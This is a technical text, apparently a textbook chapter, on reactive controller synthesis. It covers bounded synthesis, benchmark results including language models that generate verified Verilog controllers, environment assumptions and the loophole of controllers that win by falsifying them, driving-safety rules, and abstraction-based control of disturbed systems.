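The method is incomplete, because a specification may be realizable even when no choice of layers, horizon and invariant makes every short problem realizable. A horizon that is too short often causes this, since the vehicle may need to account for an obstacle beyond it. Finding a suitable invariant also requires knowledge of the task. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues can automate parts of this work. For example, given an invariant, a program can test which layers the vehicle can reach from each layer, then search the resulting graph for a route to the goal.

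### Searching for small controllers

Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, limits the size of the controller instead of the length of the plan. A program looks for a controller with at most a given number of states and increases the limit if none exists. It can express each search as a propositional formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make the formula true.

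This method also avoids making the automaton deterministic. It uses a universal co-Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence only if every run on it visits rejecting states finitely often. Because this condition applies to every run, there is no need to guess an accepting one. The automaton has at most 2^O(|φ|) states, so the translation causes only one exponential increase in size.

To prove that a proposed controller is correct, the solver assigns a number to each combination of controller state and automaton state that can occur. The number is an upper limit on how many times a run can have visited rejecting states when it reaches that combination. If a run could repeat a cycle containing a rejecting state, the count would eventually exceed any finite limit. A consistent set of numbers therefore proves that every run is acceptable.

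The search is complete in theory because there is a bound on how large a controller it has to consider. But for a formula of length 4 with four subformulas, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give a bound of (64!)², a number with 179 digits. In practice, the method works best when a small controller exists.

It can also handle requirements that conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues divide the specification into hard rules, which the controller must satisfy, and soft rules of the form Gp, which it should satisfy as far as possible. They grade each soft rule by the strongest of these guarantees that the controller achieves:

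1. p always holds;
2. p holds from some point on;
3. p holds again and again;
4. none of these.

A solver then finds a controller that satisfies all the hard rules and scores best overall on the soft ones. Unlike the minimum-violation planner for closed systems, this controller must achieve its score whatever the environment does.

### Tasks that end

LTL over finite traces has the same operators as ordinary LTL but describes finite sequences, which suits tasks that end, such as delivering a parcel. Some formulas change meaning. For example, GF p means only that p holds in the last state, because "eventually" has no later state to refer to there.

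An ordinary finite automaton can recognise these sequences. The subset construction makes it deterministic by tracking the set of states it might be in, which is simpler than the corresponding step for infinite sequences. The game is then a reachability game on the product, and the algorithm that found the 22 states of the left turn can solve it. The worst case is still doubly exponential, because the formula may need an exponentially large automaton and the subset construction can then cause a second exponential increase.

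### What current tools can solve

SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for reactive synthesis tools, provides the main evidence on how far these methods scale. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), by Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, reports the 2025 results for full LTL synthesis. Each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per problem. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems, and SemML solved 1,295. SemML's developers say it came second because new benchmarks triggered a crash that was trivial to fix.

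SemML uses machine learning to decide which part of the automaton to construct first. It labels each automaton state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied, so it can construct the next states on demand. It alternates between extending the automaton and checking whether the part built so far contains a winning strategy. A learned model uses the labels to predict which choices are likely to win. A bad prediction slows synthesis but cannot produce an incorrect controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy. *SemML*, which describes the 2025 version of the tool, claims that it is the first learning-aided method to outperform the leading conventional tools on real LTL synthesis problems.

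In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) compared the next version of SemML with competing tools on 1,585 problems from the 2025 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They trained the learned models only on synthetic data. The three tasks were to decide whether a specification is realizable, to construct a controller as a state machine, and to construct one as a circuit.

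| Tool | Realizability | State machine | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

The totals understate the differences between the tools. All the tools solved the same 924 problems in under 10 seconds, and none solved another 128 within 30 minutes, so only the remaining 533 problems separate them. On problems that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 was on average at least 2.5 times as fast as each of the others. Learning accounts for only part of the improvement over version 1.0, because the developers also rewrote the conventional steps that turn a winning strategy into a small controller.

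The user of any synthesis tool must specify which propositions the environment sets. Křetínský and colleagues illustrate synthesis with a system that must grant each request one step later, G(r iff X g), but they list the request, r, as a system proposition and the grant, g, as an environment proposition. With these roles reversed, the formula becomes the warning-lamp specification, which no controller can realize.

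*Natural Synthesis* replaces the game solver with a large reasoning model, a language model that generates a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The model reads the specification and writes a controller in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. If it classifies the specification as unrealizable, it writes a strategy for the environment instead. A model checker then tests the result. If the checker finds an error, it returns a counterexample, and the language model tries to repair its design.

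GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 problems on its first attempt, 1,449 after one repair and 1,467 after two. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 on its first attempt and 1,355 after two repairs. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 123. A problem counts as solved only if the model checker proves the design correct, so the language model's errors don't weaken the guarantee.

After repairs, GPT-5.5 solved more problems than SemML 2.0 did in any of its three tasks, but nobody ran the two under the same conditions. The comparison by Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues used the 2025 versions of the conventional tools, and the tests of SemML 2.0 used different hardware and time limits. The benchmarks are also public, so the models may have seen similar problems and solutions in training, even though the experimenters removed names and comments from the specifications. And a language model's failure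 to find a design doesn't prove that none exists, whereas a complete algorithm will decide every specification given enough time and memory.

The results don't give a maximum number of states, because some very large controllers have short descriptions. One benchmark requires a circuit that signals when all of 27 clients have finished since the last signal. The circuit must record which clients have finished, so it has 2²⁷, or more than 134 million, possible memory states, but its Verilog program has fewer than 20 lines. Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues consider such compact descriptions a key part of their method. They collected 57 families of specifications with an adjustable size, such as the number of clients, and set each to the largest size in the competition. The best conventional tools solved 19, while the language models solved about 38 on average.

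They also asked for a single design that works for every size. Finding such a design and checking a proposed one for all sizes at once are both undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do either in all cases. The experimenters instead checked each design at individual sizes up to the largest in the competition. On average, between 35 and 38 of the 57 designs passed, but a design that passed may still fail at larger sizes.

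## Assumptions about the environment

The left-turning car could guarantee arrival only if we assume that the oncoming car eventually gets through the junction. Safety guarantees can depend on assumptions too. In the car-following game, the car ahead can stop from full speed in one step. Real brakes cannot do this, so our car keeps a longer gap than it needs.

### A limit on how hard the car ahead brakes

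Suppose the model also records the speed u of the car ahead, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, and the designer assumes that u falls by at most 1 per step. This is an environment assumption, a condition on the environment's behaviour that the controller's guarantee depends on. It restricts each move separately, so the designer can build it into the game by deleting the moves that break it. The algorithm that removes losing states then runs as before.

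In the worst case, both cars brake fully. Our car covers v(v − 1)/2 cells before it stops, and the car ahead covers u(u − 1)/2. If our car is no faster than the other, it moves no further in any step, so the gap never shrinks and a gap of 1 is enough. If our car is faster, it needs a gap of

1 + v(v − 1)/2 − u(u − 1)/2.

The table gives the smallest safe gap for each pair of speeds.

| Our speed | Car ahead at 0 | Car ahead at 1 | Car ahead at 2 | Car ahead at 3 | No assumption |
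|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

When our car follows another and both are at speed 3, the assumption reduces the gap our car needs from 4 to 1, but with a gap of 1 it has to start braking at once. To hold speed 3 for another step, it needs a gap of 4, because the other car may slow to 2 in that step. Without the assumption, it would need a gap of 7.

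This guarantee no longer holds if the assumption fails. If the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry and stops within one step, our car, at speed 3 with a gap of 1, moves at least 2 cells and hits the car ahead.

Our car cannot cause this failure because it has no influence over the other car's brakes. But many useful assumptions are about doors, people and machines that react to the controller, and a synthesis algorithm can exploit their reactions.

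### Winning by making the assumption false

Synthesis tools usually combine an assumption A and a guarantee B into the formula "A implies B". This formula is true of every run in which A is false, whatever the controller does.

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that has to patrol two rooms joined by a door. The designer assumes that the door is open again and again, since otherwise the robot could not do its job, and that the door never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stops there while the door is shut and never moves again, the door cannot meet both assumptions. The specification requires the robot to patrol only if both assumptions hold, so the robot meets it without ever reaching the second room.

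Existing synthesis tools produce controllers that satisfy their specification by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, gave the GR(1) tool slugs a six-cell maze in which a robot and a moving obstacle each had two corners to visit repeatedly, and both had to pass through the same two middle cells. In the strategy that slugs returned, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass through the middle, then drives into one of the obstacle's target corners and stays there forever. If the obstacle delays at the start, the robot parks in the middle and blocks it. Another strategy lets both keep visiting their corners, but the formula doesn't require the tool to choose it.

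A controller may even succeed by doing nothing. *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) describes a factory robot arm that moves products between tools. The designer assumes that raw products keep arriving, but to keep the model finite, each product becomes raw again only after the arm has finished with it. An arm that never moves therefore cuts off its own supply and succeeds by making the assumption false. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest assuming instead that each finished product eventually returns to the in-tray.

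GR(1) synthesis closes part of this loophole by requiring the controller to keep its safety rules at least until the environment breaks one of its own. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a system that must grant every request at the next step. The client is assumed to make infinitely many requests, but never to repeat a request before it gets a grant. Under the plain implication, the system can refuse all grants. The client must then stop after one request, which violates the assumption of infinitely many requests and so satisfies the implication. GR(1) rules this out because the refusal breaks a safety rule before the client has broken any. But if the grant only has to come eventually, refusing it never breaks a safety rule, and the loophole remains.

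A controller can also stop meeting its guarantees after an assumption has failed for some other reason. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 planes arrive at once, the implication from assumptions to guarantees no longer requires the system to serve any of them, even if it could still handle most of them on time.

If no environment can meet an assumption, the controller does not have to meet its guarantees at any point. If a long list of assumptions contains a contradiction, every specification with those assumptions becomes realizable, and the synthesis tool may return an arbitrary controller.

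### Four goals

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesised system:

- Be correct: fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if no strategy can enforce the guarantees against every environment, still try to satisfy them when the environment's behaviour permits it.
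- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

The second and third goals differ in whether the controller can guarantee success. A lazy flight control system drops planes that it could certainly have served. A system that gives up stops trying because it would fail in the worst case, although the worst case may not occur. For example, it may be able to serve well over 100 planes unless they all declare an emergency at the same moment.

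The specification "A implies B", where A is the assumption about the environment and B is the system's guarantee, ensures only correctness, and a controller can satisfy it by making A false. Requiring "A and B" instead would rule this out, but a controller can rarely guarantee A, because A describes the environment's behaviour.

### Controllers that keep the assumption within reach

To achieve the fourth goal, D'Ippolito and colleagues define an assumption-preserving controller as one that never prevents the environment from fulfilling the assumptions made about it. They also define a weaker standard, the best-effort controller, which may make the assumptions unachievable only when every other controller that meets the goals would have to do so too.

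Before synthesis, a designer can test whether a controller could block the environment assumptions, A. The designer replaces the controller's goals with "false" and asks for a controller that satisfies "A implies false". Such a controller can succeed only by making A fail. If none exists from any state of the environment, no controller can block the assumptions, so every solution to the original problem is assumption-preserving. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The assumptions about the door fail it, for example, although a robot could patrol the rooms without blocking the door.

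Ehlers and colleagues instead change the synthesis algorithm. They call a controller cooperative if every finite run it can produce has some continuation in which the environment fulfils all its assumptions. The controller must still satisfy the original GR(1) specification, so its own goals are also met in that continuation. Their algorithm makes three changes to ordinary GR(1) synthesis:

- It deletes any controller move that would leave the environment without a legal reply.
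- It lets the controller wait only where some path leads out of the waiting states towards the controller's goal.
- It requires a path from every winning state to each of the environment's goals, without leaving the winning region.

The cooperative controller adds the environment's goals to its own rotation of goals, and skips one if the environment moves away from it.

In tests with a robot patrolling a 15 by 8 grid, the ordinary controller sometimes went out of its way to trap a moving obstacle in a corner, where the obstacle could no longer satisfy the assumption that it would move away. A cooperative controller may corner the obstacle only temporarily. Synthesizing the cooperative controller took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary one. In a 32 by 32 maze with about two million game positions, it took 464 seconds, compared with 28, although the two methods have the same theoretical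 complexity.

Majumdar and colleagues impose a very similar requirement, called non-conflictingness, under which it must always remain possible for the environment to meet its liveness assumptions. In their maze, this requirement produces the strategy in which the robot and the obstacle take turns in the middle. Their algorithm has four nested fixpoints, one more than ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

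A designer cannot get the same effect by adding an LTL formula to the specification. For a single recurring assumption GF p, the requirement is AG EF p. LTL cannot express this requirement, which has the same form as "a reset always stays possible".

The idea comes from supervisory control, a branch of control theory that Ramadge and Wonham founded in 1987. A supervisor restricts the behaviour of a "plant", such as a production line, and must be non-conflicting, meaning that both plant and supervisor can always still fulfil their liveness properties. Schmuck and colleagues show that an algorithm from supervisory control can solve reactive synthesis problems without falsifying the assumptions. Ordinary reactive synthesis can also solve supervisory control problems, but only under extra conditions, for example that safety rules alone can describe the plant's behaviour.

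All these algorithms guarantee that a suitable continuation exists, but not that the environment will follow it. A pedestrian who knew the controller's program could work out which moves lead to their goals, but one who doesn't know it might never make those moves.

The table compares the approaches. The ratings come from Bloem and colleagues, except in the last row, where their criteria are applied to the later algorithms.

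| Approach | Correct | Not lazy | Never gives up | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A implies B" | yes | no | no | no |
| GR(1) rule on safety violations | yes | partly | no | no |
| Robust synthesis, which limits the damage when assumptions fail | yes | yes | no | no |
| Best-effort strategies for states where the worst case is lost | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cooperative and non-conflicting GR(1) synthesis | yes | partly | no | yes |

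Bloem and colleagues found no approach that achieves all four goals. Cooperative synthesis doesn't change this, since it gives no guarantee about service after the 101st plane arrives.

### Could any environment keep the assumption?

In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) argue that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment can realize it. They treat an assumption as a set of environment strategies because an environment responds to the controller. At least one strategy must satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. Otherwise the set is empty, and any controller succeeds against every environment that satisfies the assumption, because there are none. Chatterjee and colleagues had imposed the same condition in 2008.

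The assumptions about the patrol robot's door fail this condition, because no door can keep them if the robot stands just inside it forever. The designer can repair them by replacing GF(door open) with

GF(door open or robot just inside the door).

If the robot blocks the door, it now makes this assumption true, so it still has to complete its patrol. But Ehlers and colleagues object that a designer would need such an exception for every way the robot can exploit its environment, and that these ways can be numerous and hard to find.

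Treating assumptions as sets of environment strategies does not change which problems have a solution. A controller that guarantees "A implies B" achieves B against every environment that ensures A. Conversely, if no controller can guarantee "A implies B", then some environment strategy ensures that A holds and B fails against every controller, because LTL games are determined. This strategy ensures A, so no controller can guarantee B against all environments that ensure A.

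The two definitions can still accept different controllers. Suppose a van may pull out of its bay, after which a robot turns left or right, and the assumption A is "the first time the van pulls out, the robot turns left". The van can be sure of keeping A only by never pulling out. A robot that always turns left therefore succeeds against every van that is sure to keep A, even if turning left would cause a crash. But this robot doesn't guarantee "A implies B", because if the van does pull out, the robot turns left and crashes, which satisfies A and violates B. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, give a similar example and prove that the definitions agree for the assumptions their algorithm produces, which restrict only the environment's moves.

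An assumption that the environment can realize from its initial state may become unachievable later. For example, an obstacle may be able to satisfy the assumption by avoiding corners, but if it enters one, the robot can trap it. D'Ippolito and colleagues therefore test every state of the environment, not just the initial one.

### Looking for the weakest assumption

When a specification is unrealizable, a program can compute an assumption that would make it realizable. Chatterjee and colleagues look for one that restricts the environment as little as possible. In their example with requests, cancels and grants, the assumption G(not cancel) makes the specification realizable, but a controller based on it would simply ignore the cancel signal. GF(not cancel) is weaker, though it requires the environment to stop cancelling from time to time even if nobody has made a request. A more precise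 assumption is

G(request implies X F(not cancel or grant)),

which applies only after a request and asks nothing more of the environment once the system has granted it.

There may be no single weakest assumption under which a system can meet its specification. Suppose a robot must either wait at door 1 until door 1 opens or wait at door 2 until door 2 opens. The assumption that door 1 eventually opens is enough for the robot to succeed, and so is the assumption that door 2 does. The weaker assumption that at least one of them opens is not enough, because the robot might wait at the door that stays closed.

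A logically weaker assumption can also restrict the controller. Suppose a lamp must flash one step after each signal but may never flash twice in a row. The natural assumption is that no two signals come in a row. A weaker assumption, which permits more runs, is that either no two signals come in a row or the lamp at some point flashes without a signal just before it. If the lamp ever flashes this way, the assumption is true, and the controller must meet its guarantee even if two signals come in a row, which makes the guarantee impossible to meet. The controller can therefore never safely flash the lamp unprompted, although the original specification permitted this.

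Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by restricting only the environment's moves in the game. Their method first finds all states from which the controller and environment could succeed if they worked together, then forbids every environment move that leaves this set. The forbidden moves are the smallest set that is enough for the safety part of the specification without restricting the controller, and an algorithm can find them in polynomial time.

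The second step adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. A fair move is one that the environment must make infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Finding a sufficient set from which no move can be dropped is easier, though that set may not be the smallest.

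In the left turn, the first step forbids no moves, because no single move by the oncoming car rules out a successful turn. It is enough to assume that one move is fair, meaning that the oncoming car must sometimes advance from c4 to c5 if it is in c4 again and again while the turning car waits in c8. The turning car can then guarantee arrival from all 27 collision-free states.

### Mining assumptions from counterstrategies

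Another method starts from the counterstrategy that a synthesis tool returns when a specification is unrealizable. Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011), in *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis*, search for a simple formula that describes what the counterstrategy does and propose the formula's negation as an assumption. If the specification is still unrealizable, the tool returns a new counterstrategy and the search continues.

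For the left turn, one counterstrategy is for the oncoming car to drive into c4 and stop. Every run that follows it satisfies FG(oncoming car in c4). Adding the negation of this formula, GF(oncoming car not in c4), as an assumption makes the specification realizable.

A worse assumption would also rule out the same counterstrategy, which includes a move from c3 to c4: "the oncoming car never moves from c3 to c4". This would make the turn easy, but only by assuming that no oncoming car ever crosses the junction. The game contains no information about which assumption describes real traffic, so the designer has to check each proposal.

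### Assumptions that keep every joint success

Anand and colleagues want an assumption about the environment to be sufficient, implementable and permissive. A sufficient assumption lets the controller satisfy the specification from every state where the controller and the environment could satisfy it together. An implementable assumption is one the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. A permissive assumption excludes no run that satisfies the specification.

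All three assumptions in the following table let the turning car guarantee arrival, and the oncoming driver can satisfy any of them, but only the last is permissive.

| Assumption for the left turn | A successful run that it excludes |
|---|---|
| GF(oncoming car in c6) | the oncoming car parks in c2 and the other car turns |
| GF(oncoming car not in c4) | the other car turns, then the oncoming car parks in c4 |
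| GF(oncoming car not in c4, or turning car in c9) | none |

Permissiveness matters most when several components are designed separately. If the assumption made for one component excludes a joint solution, it may conflict with another component's goals, even though the two components could have worked together.

Anand and colleagues show that three kinds of condition are enough to build such an assumption for any LTL specification:

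- the environment never makes a certain move;
- the environment makes a certain move only finitely often;
- if certain states occur infinitely often, the environment makes at least one of a group of moves infinitely often.

Their algorithm takes time at most proportional to n⁴ for a parity game with n states. It avoids the NP-hard problem because it doesn't look for the smallest assumption. In their tests on problems from the SYNTCOMP competition, it was faster than existing methods and gave better assumptions. A later method by Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, in *Contract-Based Distributed Logical Controller Synthesis*, computes assumptions for two components together, so that each can then choose its strategy independently.

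An assumption can have these formal properties and still be unreasonable. In the original car-following game, all 24 states are safe if both drivers cooperate. Forbidding only the moves that leave the cooperative region amounts to assuming that the car ahead never brakes so hard that our car hits it. This assumption is sufficient, implementable and permissive, but it lets our car follow at speed 2 with a gap of 1 and makes the driver in front responsible for not slowing down. The limit on braking is better because it describes what brakes can do, which is not part of the game.

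### Assumptions on real roads

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for driverless cars, also assumes a limit on braking. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its minimum distance to a car ahead in the same lane is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front never brakes harder than B. The last two terms are the two cars' braking distances, as in the game, and the first two allow for the response time.

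Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is

25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1 = 78 metres.

If the car in front could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the distance would be 117 metres. If it never braked harder than 4, the distance would be 39 metres. Changing B alone therefore changes the required distance by a factor of three. A lower B lets more cars use the road, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a driver who brakes harder than B.

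A violation need not cause a crash. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the formula requires a gap of 86 metres, so a car following at 78 metres is too close. But the two collide only if the car behind also performs near its worst case, accelerating until it responds and then braking gently.

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will never be in one. Its other rules limit how far a car may rely on the law. Under one, right of way is given, not taken, so a car may not drive into another just because the other should have yielded. Another requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing a different one, whoever is at fault. These rules forbid the car to be lazy, in the sense used by Bloem and colleagues.

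*Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea while the car is driving. It defines "legal safety" as never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. A conventional planner proposes a trajectory. The verifier computes all the areas that other road users could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds and checks that the trajectory avoids them. It also looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the proposed one and brings the car to a safe state. If either step fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it verified earlier instead of the new one.

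This works like staying in a winning region, but the verifier computes only the part of the region needed for the present situation. In critical urban scenes recorded from real traffic, the car followed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored all other road users. The guarantee still depends on the list of lawful behaviour. If the verifier assumed that pedestrians keep to crossings, it would have to drop that assumption for anyone detected stepping into the road elsewhere.

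In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and failed to predict her path correctly. According to the board, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The board named the safety operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

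Nobody had synthesised this system from a temporal-logic specification, so no formula stated the assumption. If it were written as a formula, "pedestrians cross only at crossings" would pass some of the formal tests, because pedestrians can keep to it whatever the car does and the car cannot force them to break it. But it is not permissive, because it excludes runs in which someone crosses elsewhere and the car stops in time. The vehicle was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres from the woman when it detected her. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop from that speed in about 28 metres.

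## Physical disturbances and broken assumptions

A car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 28 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but about 39 metres if a wet road limits braking to 5. The car-following game leaves out this uncertainty because each braking command in the game reduces the speed by an exact amount. Real commands have inexact results, and other drivers sometimes do things the designer assumed would never happen.

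### Finite models of disturbed systems

Control engineers often describe a vehicle's motion by an equation of the form

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew, with w in W.

Here x is the current state, x⁺ the next state, u the controller's command and w a disturbance such as wind. The matrices A, B and E determine how x, u and w affect the next state. The only information the controller has about w is that it lies in the bounded set W.

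To solve a game on this system, the designer divides the states into finitely many cells. The resulting abstraction must include every possible outcome, so it must have a transition from cell q to cell q′ under command u whenever Ax + Bu + Ew lies in q′ for some x in q and some w in W.

One command can therefore have several outcomes, depending on the disturbance and the vehicle's exact position in the cell. Liu, Ozay and colleagues (2013), in *Synthesis of Reactive Switching Protocols From Temporal Logic Specifications*, call a model with several outcomes per command an over-approximation. They treat both sources of uncertainty as the opponent's choice of outcome.

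Suppose a drone flying along a corridor is safe while its centre stays within a strip 120 cm wide. At each step it shifts sideways by 40 cm or holds its course, and a gust also moves it sideways by up to 35 cm. The designer divides the strip into three cells, each 40 cm wide. If the drone is in the left-hand cell and shifts right, it lands between 5 and 115 cm from the left edge. Holding course in the middle cell and shifting left in the right-hand cell give the same range. The drone can therefore stay safe forever, even though the gusts make its next cell unpredictable.

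Liveness needs extra care because the abstraction may contain loops that the vehicle cannot follow. Liu and colleagues' model doesn't record how long a move takes, so the traffic lights in it could change infinitely often before a car leaves its cell. They rule this out with an added assumption wherever they can prove that the vehicle must leave. One way to prove this is to find a quantity that falls at a fixed rate or faster while the vehicle is in the cell. For example, a car that always drives forward at 1 metre per second or more must leave a 10-metre cell within 10 seconds.

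### Who chooses the disturbance

A model can have the same states and arrows as the real system (the plant) and still be wrong for synthesis. Suppose the drone has three states: Middle, Shelf and Wall. In Middle, the command "push" leads to Shelf in calm air and to Wall in a gust. The model has the same two arrows but labels them as separate commands, a for Shelf and b for Wall.

Bisimulation is the usual test of whether two transition systems are equivalent. It requires each move in either system to have a matching move in the other. The drone and its model pass this test. A controller for the model chooses *a* and reaches Shelf, but *a* stands for "push, in calm air", and the drone's controller cannot make the air calm. Pola and Tabuada (2007) object in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* that bisimulation and its approximate versions do not distinguish control inputs from disturbances,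 so a strategy found on the model may fail on the plant.

Alternating simulation corrects this by putting the quantifiers in the order of the game. For a plant state x and a matching model state q, it requires that

for every model command there is a plant command such that, for every disturbance, the plant's next state matches some outcome of the model command.

The drone's model fails this test because "push" is the only plant command that could stand for command *a*, and a gust during "push" leads to Wall, which is not an outcome of *a*. The model passes if it instead has a single command with arrows to both Shelf and Wall. The game then correctly shows that the drone cannot be sure of reaching Shelf.

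*A Simpler Alternative* (2022) explains the alternating condition as requiring the plant's controller to be at least as powerful as the model's, and the model's environment to be at least as powerful as the plant's. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) notes that the ordinary and alternating conditions coincide for deterministic systems. Planners for closed systems therefore don't need to distinguish them.

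### Controllers that see only the cell

Alternating simulation guarantees that a controller for the plant exists, but that controller may be hard to build. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, identify two problems. First, the controller may need the exact state as input. In one of their examples, two plant states share a cell of the abstraction, and each needs a different command to leave it. Alternating simulation holds because some command works in each state, but a controller that receives only the cell cannot select the right one. Second, the finished controller may have to contain the whole abstraction, which can have billions of transitions.

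Their alternative, the feedback refinement relation, requires the same command to work in the model and the plant. For a plant state x in cell q, it has two conditions:

- every command that the model allows in q is available in x;
- if the plant takes that command, every cell that contains the resulting state is among the model's outcomes.

The controller can then consist of the strategy computed for the model and a sensor that reports the cell. Reissig and colleagues prove that this design works with every controller for the model if and only if the relation holds.

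This simplicity limits the controller, which has to give the same command throughout a cell. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) therefore recommends choosing the relation according to the kind of controller the engineer can build.

This restriction reduces the size of the gusts the drone can tolerate. If the drone knew its exact position and could shift by any distance up to 60 cm, it could always aim for the centre line and tolerate gusts of up to 60 cm. If it knows only that it is in a cell h cm wide, its position after any shift is still uncertain by h cm, so it can tolerate gusts of at most (120 − h)/2 cm.

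| Information about position | Largest gust the drone can tolerate |
|---|---|
| one cell of 120 cm | 0 cm |
| two cells of 60 cm | 30 cm |
| three cells of 40 cm | 40 cm |
| six cells of 20 cm | 50 cm |
| exact position | 60 cm |

With gusts of 35 cm, synthesis finds no safe strategy on the two-cell model, although one exists on the three-cell model. A failure on an abstraction therefore doesn't prove that the task is impossible. But smaller cells require much more computation, since halving their width in each of n dimensions multiplies their number by 2ⁿ.

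The way the designer computes the arrows matters too. Reissig and colleagues synthesised a controller for a simulated vehicle that had to patrol forever between two places in a maze. No disturbance acted on the vehicle, so the uncertainty came entirely from the cells. They found the possible outcomes by bounding how far apart two vehicles could drift in one time step if they started in the same cell and received the same command.

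Their bound depends on the command. For a slow, straight move, it increases the uncertainty in each position coordinate from 0.1 to about 0.108. A cruder bound that assumes the worst command for every move increases it to about 0.129. The finer bound produced a model with 37,266,181 transitions, which the computer built in 2.25 seconds, and it found a strategy in another 0.54 seconds. The cruder bound produced a model with 43,288,873 transitions, only 16% more, but no strategy existed in that model.

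In another example, a simulated DC-9 airliner landed from a height of 55 metres under disturbance. The thrust could differ from the command by up to 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by up to 0.25 degrees, and the measurements contained small errors. The aircraft had to get below 2.5 metres while descending at less than 0.91 metres per second. The model had about 9.3 million cells and 20 commands, with an average of about 50 possible outcomes for each combination of cell and command. Building its 9.38 billion transitions took 674 seconds, and finding a strategy took 26.

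### Safe sets without cells

For safety specifications, the designer can also work directly with continuous states. A robust invariant set C contains only safe states and satisfies the same condition as a winning region: for each x in C there is a command u such that Ax + Bu + Ew lies in C for every w in W. The greatest-fixpoint iteration from the safety game still applies, but it may never finish, because it can keep removing smaller and smaller sets of states.

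A balancing robot provides a one-dimensional example. Suppose it must keep its lean below 5 degrees in either direction. At each step the lean grows by half, the motor can correct it by up to 1 degree, and a push changes it by up to 0.4 degrees:

x⁺ = 1.5x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.4.

If a round keeps all leans up to c, the next round keeps those up to (c + 0.6)/1.5. The bounds are 5, 3.73, 2.89, 2.33 and so on, approaching 1.2 degrees without reaching it, so every set the iteration produces contains some leans from which the robot can fall. The set of leans up to 1.2 degrees is robustly invariant. Without pushes, the limit would be 2 degrees.

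The designer can avoid this problem by starting from a small invariant set and enlarging it. In this example, leans up to 0.4 degrees form such a set, because the motor can cancel the growth completely and leave only the effect of the latest push. Successive rounds raise the limit to 0.67 degrees, 0.84 degrees and so on. Each set is invariant, so the designer can stop at any round.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the corresponding method for continuous time. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to danger, with negative values for unsafe states. The value V(x, t) is the smallest distance that the controller can guarantee between time t and the end of the planning period, if the disturbance does its worst. For a system that moves at rate f(x, u, w), V satisfies

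min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0.

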